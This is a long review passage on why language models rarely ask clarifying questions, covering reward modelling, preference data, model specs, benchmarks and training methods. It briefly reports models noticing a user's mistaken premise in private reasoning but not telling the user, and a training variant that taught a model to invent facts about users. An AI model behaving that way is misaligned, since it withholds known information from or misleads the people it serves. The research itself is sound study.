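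If the developer polls all the users and keeps only the majority's choice, answering wins. If the developer keeps every vote, the reward model has to fit a 60 percent preference for the answer. A Bradley–Terry model, which turns score differences into preference probabilities, fits this with a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of answering. If a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters decides each comparison, the answer wins about 65 percent of the time and the difference grows to about 0.61.

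Each person gets one vote regardless of how much the question affects them, even though it makes the first group worse off by 0.1 and the second group better off by 0.9. This distorts the preference data more when a mistake does harm. In the earlier example of deleting "the old report", 95 percent of users would prefer the assistant to go ahead, because it has the right file. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward difference of about 2.9 in favour of deleting, although asking was the better policy.

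For requests like the one about molds, the vote leads to the wrong policy when the best guess is right for between 50 and 90 percent of users. The vote is right outside that range, because most people prefer the question below 50 percent and answering is better on average above 90 percent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result about hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as which kind of mold the rater had in mind. When hidden context is present, a Bradley–Terry model trained on randomly chosen pairs ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the others. A model trained to predict numerical ratings of usefulness would instead recover each reply's average value, which puts the question first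 in this example.

Their theorem also implies that the outcome depends on which other replies are compared. If the only other candidate is an answer about metal casting, the fungi answer still ranks first. But if there are also two replies that are useless to everybody, the clarifying question ranks above it. Everyone prefers the question to a useless reply, whereas people who want metal casting are indifferent between a useless reply and the fungi answer. Counting indifference as half a win, the question beats the other replies 75 percent of the time on average, and the fungi answer 70 percent. This effect would presumably help clarifying questions less with present-day assistants, because few of their replies are useless to everybody.

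Raters could also avoid the error by judging on behalf of everyone who might have sent the message, but noticing the second meaning and estimating how common it is are a lot to expect from someone comparing two short texts. A developer can instead label replies by how well the later turns go for different users.

### An early measurement

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and models act to establish shared understanding in conversation, which linguists call grounding. They counted three acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a student described being the leader of the class and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question accepts what the person said and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I understand", only signals understanding.

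The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts.

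| Share of messages | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

This is a fair comparison of single messages because the model was given the same history as the person. It is less informative about how an assistant handles a vague first request, because by the middle of these conversations the human expert had already asked some of the necessary questions. The gap also varied. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

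To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues first trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to imitate conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, using pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and tested them on the emotional support conversations, measuring how well the model agreed with the human supporter, beyond chance, about when to use each act.

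More imitation training made no detectable difference to this agreement. Agreement fell for all three acts as preference training increased, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements. It also fell in versions of Llama 7B trained on human preferences with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF.

How often the models asked is a separate matter.

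| Share of messages | Follow-ups | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral after imitation | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama after imitation | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama after DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama after PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions became less common in every case, but clarifications hardly changed and in two cases became slightly more common. The clarification counts are also tiny. A hundred conversations of 22 messages contain roughly 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral went from about five clarifications to about ten.

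The experiment is therefore good evidence that preference training on these datasets reduced follow-up questions and made the models' timing less like people's, but it does not show that the training made them clarify less. The fall in follow-ups still matters for eliciting needs, because this scheme would probably count a librarian's question about what the information is for as a follow-up.

### What preference datasets contain

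Shaikh and colleagues also searched the training data for questions. Only 12 percent of the UltraChat samples had an assistant reply containing a question. In UltraFeedback, 13.8 percent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of rejected ones, a gap too large to be chance in a dataset of that size.

The search result is still weak evidence about clarification. The search counted every question, so a polite "Would you like to know more?" at the end of a full answer counted the same as a question about an ambiguous word. The preferences in UltraFeedback also came from a language model, so they provide little evidence of what human raters do.

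*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of human judgments using each rater's choice, not just the combined label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements that the researchers read closely, an underspecified task contributed to 20 and 22 percent respectively.

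For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One reply described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request, but a majority label would mark one as simply better. If the samples are typical, this sort of disagreement affects about 8 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 5 percent in HelpSteer2. These figures do not measure how often raters rejected a clarifying question.

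The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these data gave the two responses in a pair about as large a difference in score when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Using the size of that difference to identify pairs that had divided the raters worked slightly worse than guessing. In the molds example, a well-fitted reward model would score answering only slightly higher, but these results suggest that a real one might score it much higher.

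Removing the disagreements beforehand does not help, because they are evidence that a request had several readings. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply, which made the models better at detecting disagreement.

A majority label can also depend heavily on who did the rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference when asked for one. In two RLHF datasets, leaving out raters who answered inconsistently reversed the majority's judgment about harmfulness on 18.6 percent of prompts. Those judgments were about values, so the figure can't be applied directly to clarifying questions.

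### Other reasons to answer at once

RLHF would encourage models to ask good questions if raters preferred them to immediate answers. Models could also learn to answer immediately for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences.

Models may answer immediately because they see too few clarifying questions during imitation training. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models mostly answered directly, and took the right action on almost none of the ambiguous turns. Further imitation training quickly taught them when to ask, although they still often gave a wrong answer after the user's reply. Suitable examples can evidently change the habit, but this doesn't prove that a lack of them caused it.

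The instructions given to raters may matter as well. Raters told to reward complete answers will naturally give lower scores to replies that ask a question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on whether rewording the rater's task alone can change what the labels reflect. Some people were asked which of two paths they preferred, and others which had "better immediate outcomes". A developer could similarly ask raters which reply would leave the user better off at the end of the conversation. That would encourage raters to think ahead, but as the molds example shows, a rater thinking of only one kind of user could still choose the direct answer.

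Benchmarks can have a similar effect even if they aren't in the training data. If a test gives credit only for correct answers, a clarifying question scores zero, and a developer who uses the test to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that answers. Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to underspecified requests out of ten, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 and replies that covered several possible answers averaged 8.48. That preference may be partly justified, since covering both meanings of "molds" was nearly as good as asking. In six underspecified cases from WildBench, a benchmark based on real users' requests, one model asked for clarification instead of answering, and its reply lost in five.

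*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a benchmark that gives credit for asking useful questions and stopping at the right time. Models with high accuracy did not always have a good policy for asking questions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss this weakness.

Finally, a model may answer because its instructions tell it to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent. But when answering the same questions, they almost never asked for clarification, and even the Claude models did so at most about 5 percent of the time.

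Su and Cardie attribute the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it to training that rewards an answer more than an admission of uncertainty, but they did not test this by varying the training. In the second test, they also asked the models to answer the question directly, which gave the models another reason not to ask anything. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

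*One More Turn, Less Regret* reports that changing the prompt alone can alter a model's policy. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that whether a model answered or asked varied a lot with both the model and its instructions. Larger models often answered directly whatever the prompt, while the small OLMo2-7B often asked for clarification.

Instructions can easily make a model ask more questions, but getting it to ask them at the right time is much harder. Shaikh and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, use follow-up questions and acknowledge what the person said, without overdoing it. The share of its emotional support messages with a follow-up question rose from 11 to 42 percent, well above the 28 percent for people. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2 percent, but the model did not use them at the points where people did.

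### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version has a section headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among the guidelines. OpenAI said in its announcement that users and developers can override guidelines, so a company that builds a product on one of its models can instruct the model to go ahead without asking.

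The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October applies the same idea to models that take actions. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while keeping side effects under control.

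Together, these rules resemble the calculation for the old report because both make the choice depend on how much harm a mistake would do. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 18, 2026 update to the spec also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which are a common source of misstated requests.

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself, and to find the best action where rules would fail. Under this approach, the model would judge case by case whether to ask before answering. It could then account for differences between users that a general rule could miss, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the model asked when it should have.

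These documents describe intended behaviour, which a model may not follow. But they provide another explanation for immediate answers. An agent that fills in a missing detail and carries on may be doing what its developer wanted, whatever the raters preferred.

### What experiments have tested

In the clearest experimental result, the labels mattered more than the method. Zhang, Knox and Choi used DPO, the same method that made Shaikh's models ask fewer follow-up questions, but labelled replies as preferred according to what happened after the user answered. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer then asked 56 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward good clarifying questions, which raised a model's success on booking and similar tasks from 26 to 46 percent.

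Ordinary preference training can make a model better at serving a user's purpose. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested advice from successive versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B. On the benchmark's trap cases, 31 percent of the base model's replies missed the user's goal. That share stayed about the same after imitation training and fell to 8 percent after DPO. The benchmark did not measure whether the models asked questions. The result is still compatible with the account of single-turn data, because the difficulty arises when a message leaves out the user's goal. If the goal is apparent from the message, a rater can see whether a reply serves it.

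The claim that human raters reject clarifying questions because they can't see the next turn is still an inference. Zhang, Knox and Choi compared their labels with those of a conventional reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, but only for ranking clarifying questions against one another. Their labels were better for choosing a useful question, but the comparison didn't test whether single-turn labels make a model ask less. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) call it "likely" that RLHF inhibits this kind of dialogue, though they cite Shaikh and colleagues for this and don't test it themselves.

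A direct test would start with one model and a set of reply pairs, each containing an answer and a clarifying question. Some human raters would see only the two replies, while others would also see how the conversation continued. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on each group's labels, using the same method, and count how often each copy asked a clarifying question. If only the copy trained on the first group's labels asked less often than the original model, the missing turns would be the cause. If both copies asked less often, the likely explanation would be that raters who already have the right answer see no need for a question.

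## How models behave when a request leaves something out

Models usually do worse when a request omits a detail they need, and letting them ask about it recovers only part of the loss. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers take a task that a model can already do, remove a detail from the instructions, and let the model question a simulated user who knows the detail. They then compare the model's performance with its performance when given the full instructions.

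The researchers know the need in advance, as in the covert tests of librarians. They can also tell whether the missing detail mattered, because they test the same model on the task with and without it.

### One task from start to finish

*LHAW*, from February 2026, includes a task set in a simulated software company. In the complete request, an agent must find a spreadsheet of survey respondents and make a formatted copy of one of its sheets. All values must be centred, and the header cells must have a sky-blue background, specified by its exact colour code, #87CEEB.

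A language model first picks out details that the researchers could remove from a request. It scores each one for how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, so that the researchers can favour details that are important and hard to guess. The model then rewrites the request. If the detail is a background colour, it can delete the colour and leave only an instruction to change the background, or it can make the wording vague ("a specific shade of blue") or generic ("an appropriate color"). Deletion doesn't always leave sensible English. For example, removing the centring from a request to centre cell values leaves an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells".

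The agent can now choose a colour or ask the simulated user, another language model that has the complete request and a list of what is missing. If the agent asks which colour to use, the simulated user gives it the colour code. The benchmark then checks the spreadsheet against the complete request, so an agent that guessed a different blue would presumably fail the colour check.

Before a rewritten task enters the benchmark, agents attempt it several times without the missing detail. The researchers call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill it. They discard any version that has become a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

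### How much questions recover

The finished benchmark has 285 rewritten tasks from three existing collections. The researchers tested five models on two of the collections and four on the third, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Collection | Complete request | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
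| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The losses do not measure the effect of an ordinary omission, because the researchers chose tasks that the models could do when nothing was missing, then made half of the MCP-Atlas items ones where agents had failed without the detail. On those 50 items, GPT-5.2 solved 14 percent without questions and 76 percent with them. On the 20 benign items, where agents could work out the missing detail themselves, it solved 95 percent without questions and 85 percent when it could ask. That is a difference of only two tasks, but it gives no sign that asking helped.

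The models differed in how often they asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and stayed at 79 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But more questions did not always bring more success. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, though Sonnet asked about half as many questions.

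A language model also checked for faults in the attempts where an agent had asked something. It flagged GPT-5.2 for over-clarifying, which includes asking about things the request already stated, in 38 percent of these attempts, and the other models in 8 to 22 percent. It flagged Gemini 3 Flash for under-clarifying in 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro in 27 percent, but the other three were only slightly lower, at 21 to 25 percent. These figures exclude attempts with no questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in half of its MCP-Atlas attempts, so it probably under-clarifies much more often than the 31 percent suggests.

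GPT-5.2 was also flagged for under-clarifying in 21 percent of its attempts. An agent can easily make both mistakes at once by asking several unnecessary questions and leaving out the important one.

In a separate trial, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30 percent of office tasks when a detail was deleted from the request and 19 percent when a vague phrase replaced it. According to *LHAW*, a phrase such as "the file" often leads an agent to make a confident but wrong assumption, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

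These agents had more encouragement to ask than most assistants get. Their instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information and that a grader would look for exact answers. The agents also adjusted to what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the instructions described a user waiting in a live session to help, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. The additional 142 questions raised the average score for partly completed work by about nine points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds the interruptions, which the benchmark does not measure.

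### Scoring the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret*, from July 2026, does put a price on questions. Each item is an ambiguous request with several possible meanings, one of which the simulated user has in mind. The model can ask up to five times before it answers, and receives a reward for the whole conversation:

reward = 1 if it settles on the right meaning, otherwise 0 − cost of the words it wrote − penalties

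The penalties cover questions that don't help to separate the meanings, questions asked after the meaning is already clear, and failure to answer by the end. The benchmark compares the model's reward with that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and which details distinguish them. Regret is the difference:

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

A further measure, normalized regret, divides this by how much clarification could have helped:

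normalized regret = regret ÷ (planner's reward − reward of the best immediate answer)

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and each question lowers the score by 0.1. The planner asks once and scores 0.9, while guessing scores 0.5 on average. A model that asks one needless extra question before answering correctly scores 0.8, so its regret is 0.1 and its normalized regret is 0.1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. If it asks five questions in total, it scores 0.5, the same as the average for guessing, and its normalized regret is 1. Penalties would make both results worse.

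The main test used factual questions such as where Fort Amsterdam is, a name shared by several forts.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and scored hardly better than an immediate guess on this measure. Asking too few questions also hurt results. K2-V2 almost never asked one and found the right meaning only 39 percent of the time.

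K2-Think V2's extreme score reflects the benchmark's scoring method more than how annoying the model would be to use. The benchmark penalizes every token the assistant produces but ignores the user's reply, so a short question that takes ten minutes to answer gets a smaller penalty than a long one that needs only a yes. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which models are concise, but a weaker guide to how much work they make for the user.

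The researchers also tried two prompt-only remedies. One added a sample conversation in which the assistant asks which city a "City-County Building" is in, gets the answer and then replies. The other explained when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples. The sample conversation reduced normalized regret from 0.746 to 0.736 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and from 0.745 to 0.740 for Llama 4 Maverick, but both models found the right meaning slightly less often. The explanation reduced it further, to 0.710 and 0.727, without lowering accuracy. Both effects are small, and even with the explanation the models remained much closer to an immediate guess than to the planner.

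The models did worst at recommending products, where a request might match several items and the assistant had to find out which one the user wanted. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models, with a normalized regret of 0.99, while Grok 4.1 Fast had 2.01. By this measure, none of them did appreciably better than recommending a product immediately.

### Research agents seldom ask

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary use because nothing in the agents' instructions suggested that a request might be incomplete. Its omissions were also based on real behaviour. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their question whenever a report was unsatisfactory. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first versions most often lacked scope, such as a period or population (45 percent), followed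 by precise terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer (33 percent).

The study removed scope, technical terms and preferences from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the reports against the complete questions. Removing all three lowered scores by between about a quarter and two thirds. Removing scope or technical terms generally lowered scores more than removing preferences.

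In one example, the complete question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Missing details did not significantly change how often the cited sources supported the agents' claims. With all the details removed, about 51 percent of one agent's cited sources and 69 percent of another's supported the claims, much the same as for complete questions. A reader therefore could not tell from checking the citations that the report had answered a different question.

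These are the agents' responses on one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in fewer than 2 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of its MCP-Atlas attempts. The difference is probably due largely to the warning in that experiment's instructions, though the models and tasks also differed.

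In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of noticing the gap. The agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, as the study suggests, so this doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. There was also no simulated user to correct the assumption. For the same reason, the study can't show how much the agents that asked would have gained from an answer.

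### When the details arrive late

Asking is worthwhile only if the model can use the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models combine details that arrive over several messages. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message.

One item began, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages gave his rate of 20 snowballs an hour, his goal of 60, and the melting rate of two every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give an answer of three hours.

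Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39 percent lower when the details arrived over several messages instead of all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved about 95 percent of the original score, so rewording the request explains little of the loss. The models could still do the tasks in their best runs, where scores fell by only about 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

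In the conference version, Laban and colleagues (2026) report that splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. They trace it partly to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their wrong answers when the missing details arrive. Telling the model to expect details to arrive gradually improved results by only about 1 percent. Repeating all earlier details in every message helped more, but the models still did worse than they did with complete instructions.

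This weakens the case for asking, because the usual calculation assumes that the helper uses the reply correctly. In the molds example, asking yields 0.9 because the librarian always fetches the right book after hearing the answer. If a model used the reply correctly only 75 percent of the time, asking would yield 0.65, barely more than the 0.6 from guessing. The incomplete recovery in *LHAW* may have a similar cause, since GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every MCP-Atlas attempt but solved only 74 percent of the tasks it could do with a complete request.

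But the simulated user supplied another detail whether or not the model had asked for one, so the experiment did not test clarifying questions. Much of the trouble came from answering too soon, and a model that asks before answering has no wrong answer of its own to rely on. The results therefore also support asking early and restating the whole request once the user has replied.

The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the 39 percent figure may not apply to current ones. Researchers have kept using the test. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adds a search for documents before each reply, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) and *MAIGO* (2026) train models to close the gap.

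### What a simulated user leaves out

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually easy to deal with because they know the missing fact, have time to answer and do not get annoyed. *One More Turn, Less Regret* tested less helpful users. With vague users, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. With users who sometimes contradicted themselves, its reward was 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick found the right meaning about as often with difficult users as with cooperative ones, but needed more questions.

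The missing detail also has only one right value. The spreadsheet must use #87CEEB, but a real manager might be happy with any pale blue and find a question about it tiresome, or might not know what colour they want until they see one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examines conversations in which the user's intention changes along the way, which can't happen in tests with a fixed detail.

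A more serious weakness is that the simulated user knows only the complete request. In the MCP-Atlas part of *LHAW*, the researchers told it to say that it wasn't sure or couldn't remember if the agent asked about anything else. An agent that asked what the results were for would usually have learned nothing, because most tasks don't include a purpose. Yet in Nordlie's library recordings, purpose changed the direction of a search more often than anything else did. These tests reward an agent for finding the deleted words, and they can make asking about purpose look like a waste of time.

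They also provide little evidence about requests that are already complete. Every item in *One More Turn, Less Regret* is ambiguous, so a model that always asked one good question would do well. Halldorsson and Murfin's experiment had the same problem. The benign items in *LHAW* partly address it, but they make up only 70 of the 285 items.

### When the request asks for the wrong thing

Deleting a detail produces an underspecified request, and almost never a misstated one. Two benchmarks from September 2026 deal with misstated requests directly.

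*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 requests that rest on a misconception. In one, a baker says that the frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes and asks how to thicken it. The cupcakes are still warm, so the baker needs to let them cool. Most of the requests are synthetic, but 1,741 come from discussions on Stack Overflow and related sites in which someone mentioned the XY problem.

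On the Stack Overflow items, the five models included a solution to the stated request in 75 to 86 percent of replies and a solution to the underlying problem in 59 to 71 percent. People's answers included a solution to the underlying problem about as often, at 67 percent. People differed more from the models in how they handled the misconception. They steered the user away from the mistaken approach, or offered only the better one, in 79 percent of answers, compared with 47 to 60 percent for the models.

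The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers used the human answers to work out what each user needed. The models also seemed better at recognising those needs than their replies showed. Given a choice between a literal answer and one that addressed the underlying problem, they picked the second for 71 to 84 percent of the Stack Overflow items. Telling them the user's real aim improved their answers, though most still fell short of people's. Each model gave a single reply, so the benchmark didn't test whether asking "What are you trying to do?" would have helped.

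*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the task complete but added a confident, wrong suggestion from the user, such as a mistaken diagnosis of a software fault. A model could succeed by ignoring the suggestion, but performance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67 to 36 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 from 68 to 62 percent.

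The prompt still contained the real task, so the experiment tests whether models stick to the user's need when the user proposes a bad way of meeting it, not whether they can discover that need. In simulated customer service conversations, three Gemini models usually recognised the problem in their private reasoning, but failed to tell the user in 23 to 34 percent of those cases. A general warning about misleading suggestions made them more likely to tell the user, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 15 percent lower in these conversations than it did without the bad suggestion.

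## Training on what happens after the question

A developer can test whether a clarifying question was useful by letting the conversation continue and checking whether the user ends up with what they wanted. Four methods from 2024 and early 2025 train models this way, with simulated users. Each improved on the model it started from, but some of the improvement came from using the user's replies better, not from asking better questions. Later experiments with real people suggest that simulated users can be a poor guide to human ones.

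### Counting the users who get their answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi's training method made Llama 2 ask clarifying questions far more often. It starts with queries that several people have already answered, and treats each distinct answer as the one expected by a user who meant the query that way. When the model proposes a clarifying question, a simulated user for each reading replies, and the model then gives each user a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected, while a direct answer is scored by the share of users whose expected answer it gives without a question. The reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

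Suppose two people ask how long a football match lasts. One means soccer and expects "90 minutes", while the other means American football and expects "60 minutes".

| Reply | Soccer reader ends with | American football reader ends with | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 of 2 |
| "Soccer or American football?" | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 of 2 |
| "Professional or amateur?" | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 of 2 |

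A single rater thinking of soccer would probably prefer the direct answer over asking either question. Counting outcomes reverses that label for the question about the sport. The label stays the same for the question about professionals, because both users say "professional", the model still assumes soccer, and a tie counts in favor of the direct answer.

The tie rule discourages questions that help nobody, but it does not otherwise penalize asking. The method also gives each interpretation equal weight, however common it is. If 95 percent of people who ask about molds mean the fungi, the method still simulates one user for each meaning and favors asking, whereas answering immediately was better in the earlier calculation.

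The queries came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches, and AmbigQA, which adds further answers to the ambiguous ones. Of the 1,960 test queries, 1,172 were ambiguous, and these had 3.7 answers each on average. For training, the researchers generated six clarifying questions per query and used DPO to favour the better ones. They compared their way of ranking the questions with one that used a reward model trained on single-turn preferences and one that measured how probable the expected answers became after the users replied. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of expected answers that a system gave with the share of its answers that were expected.

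| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, probability of expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, users who got their answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking questions by their outcome beat the single-turn reward model by four to six points. But asking also helped on unambiguous queries, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first, a larger gain than on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. The gain may instead have come from hints, because the simulated users had been told the answer, unlike someone who really wants to know it. The researchers discarded replies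 that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down an answer without stating it.

The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, and would have scored 23.4 if it had asked equally often but at random. Its choices agreed with people's judgments about which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. A separate model trained only to make this decision agreed 59.0 percent of the time but led to slightly worse answers. One reason may be that asking about an ambiguous query doesn't help if the model can't use the reply.

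### Comparing a conversation with an informed reply

A program can check a factual answer against a list, but it can't check advice that way. STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues' method, therefore has a well-informed model write the ideal reply beforehand.

The method uses three models. The roleplayer has a hidden persona, which is a paragraph describing an invented person. The questioner receives that person's request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and asks the roleplayer questions. The oracle, GPT-4, receives both the persona and the request and writes a personalised reply without any conversation.

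To judge the questions, the researchers use a language model to score each conversation by how probable it makes the oracle's reply. A vegetarian recipe, for example, becomes more probable after a user has said that they don't eat meat. For every pairing of persona and request, they simulate ten conversations of up to three turns and train the original questioner on the questions from the highest-scoring one. The improved questioner then produces the next round of conversations, and the process repeats.

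The data consisted of 25,500 pairings of a request with a persona, drawn from 550 everyday requests and 110 personas. The questioner was Mistral 7B. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the original model's on 72 percent of the test pairings. When weaker models played the user, the figure was at most 65 percent with one and 62 percent with the other, so some of what the questioner had learned was specific to the model that played the user in training.

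Better questions explain only part of the 72 percent win rate. When the original model wrote the final replies to the trained questioner's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57 percent and then fell back to 50. The training also taught the questioner to use what the user said, which is why Andukuri and colleagues included its own final replies in the training. When they left these out, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they used the oracle's replies instead, the model learned to invent facts about the user, because the oracle had used details that never came up in the conversation.

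The oracle's replies are also an odd measure of need, because the score rewards finding out about the person, which is only partly the same as finding out what they need. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who likes sailing and has been exchanging mysterious letters with a stranger. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, the oracle mentions both the sailing and the letters. Asking about her hobbies would therefore make this reply more probable, even though few people need to discuss sailing to prepare for an interview.

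STaR-GATE can't teach a model whether to ask at all, because the researchers fixed the number of turns in advance.

### Asking and answering at the same point

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the decision whether to ask or answer. Its method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled as a clarifying question or an answer. For every turn, the reply in the dataset is the preferred one, and another model writes a rejected reply of the other type. Both replies follow the same conversation history, so they differ mainly in whether they ask or answer.

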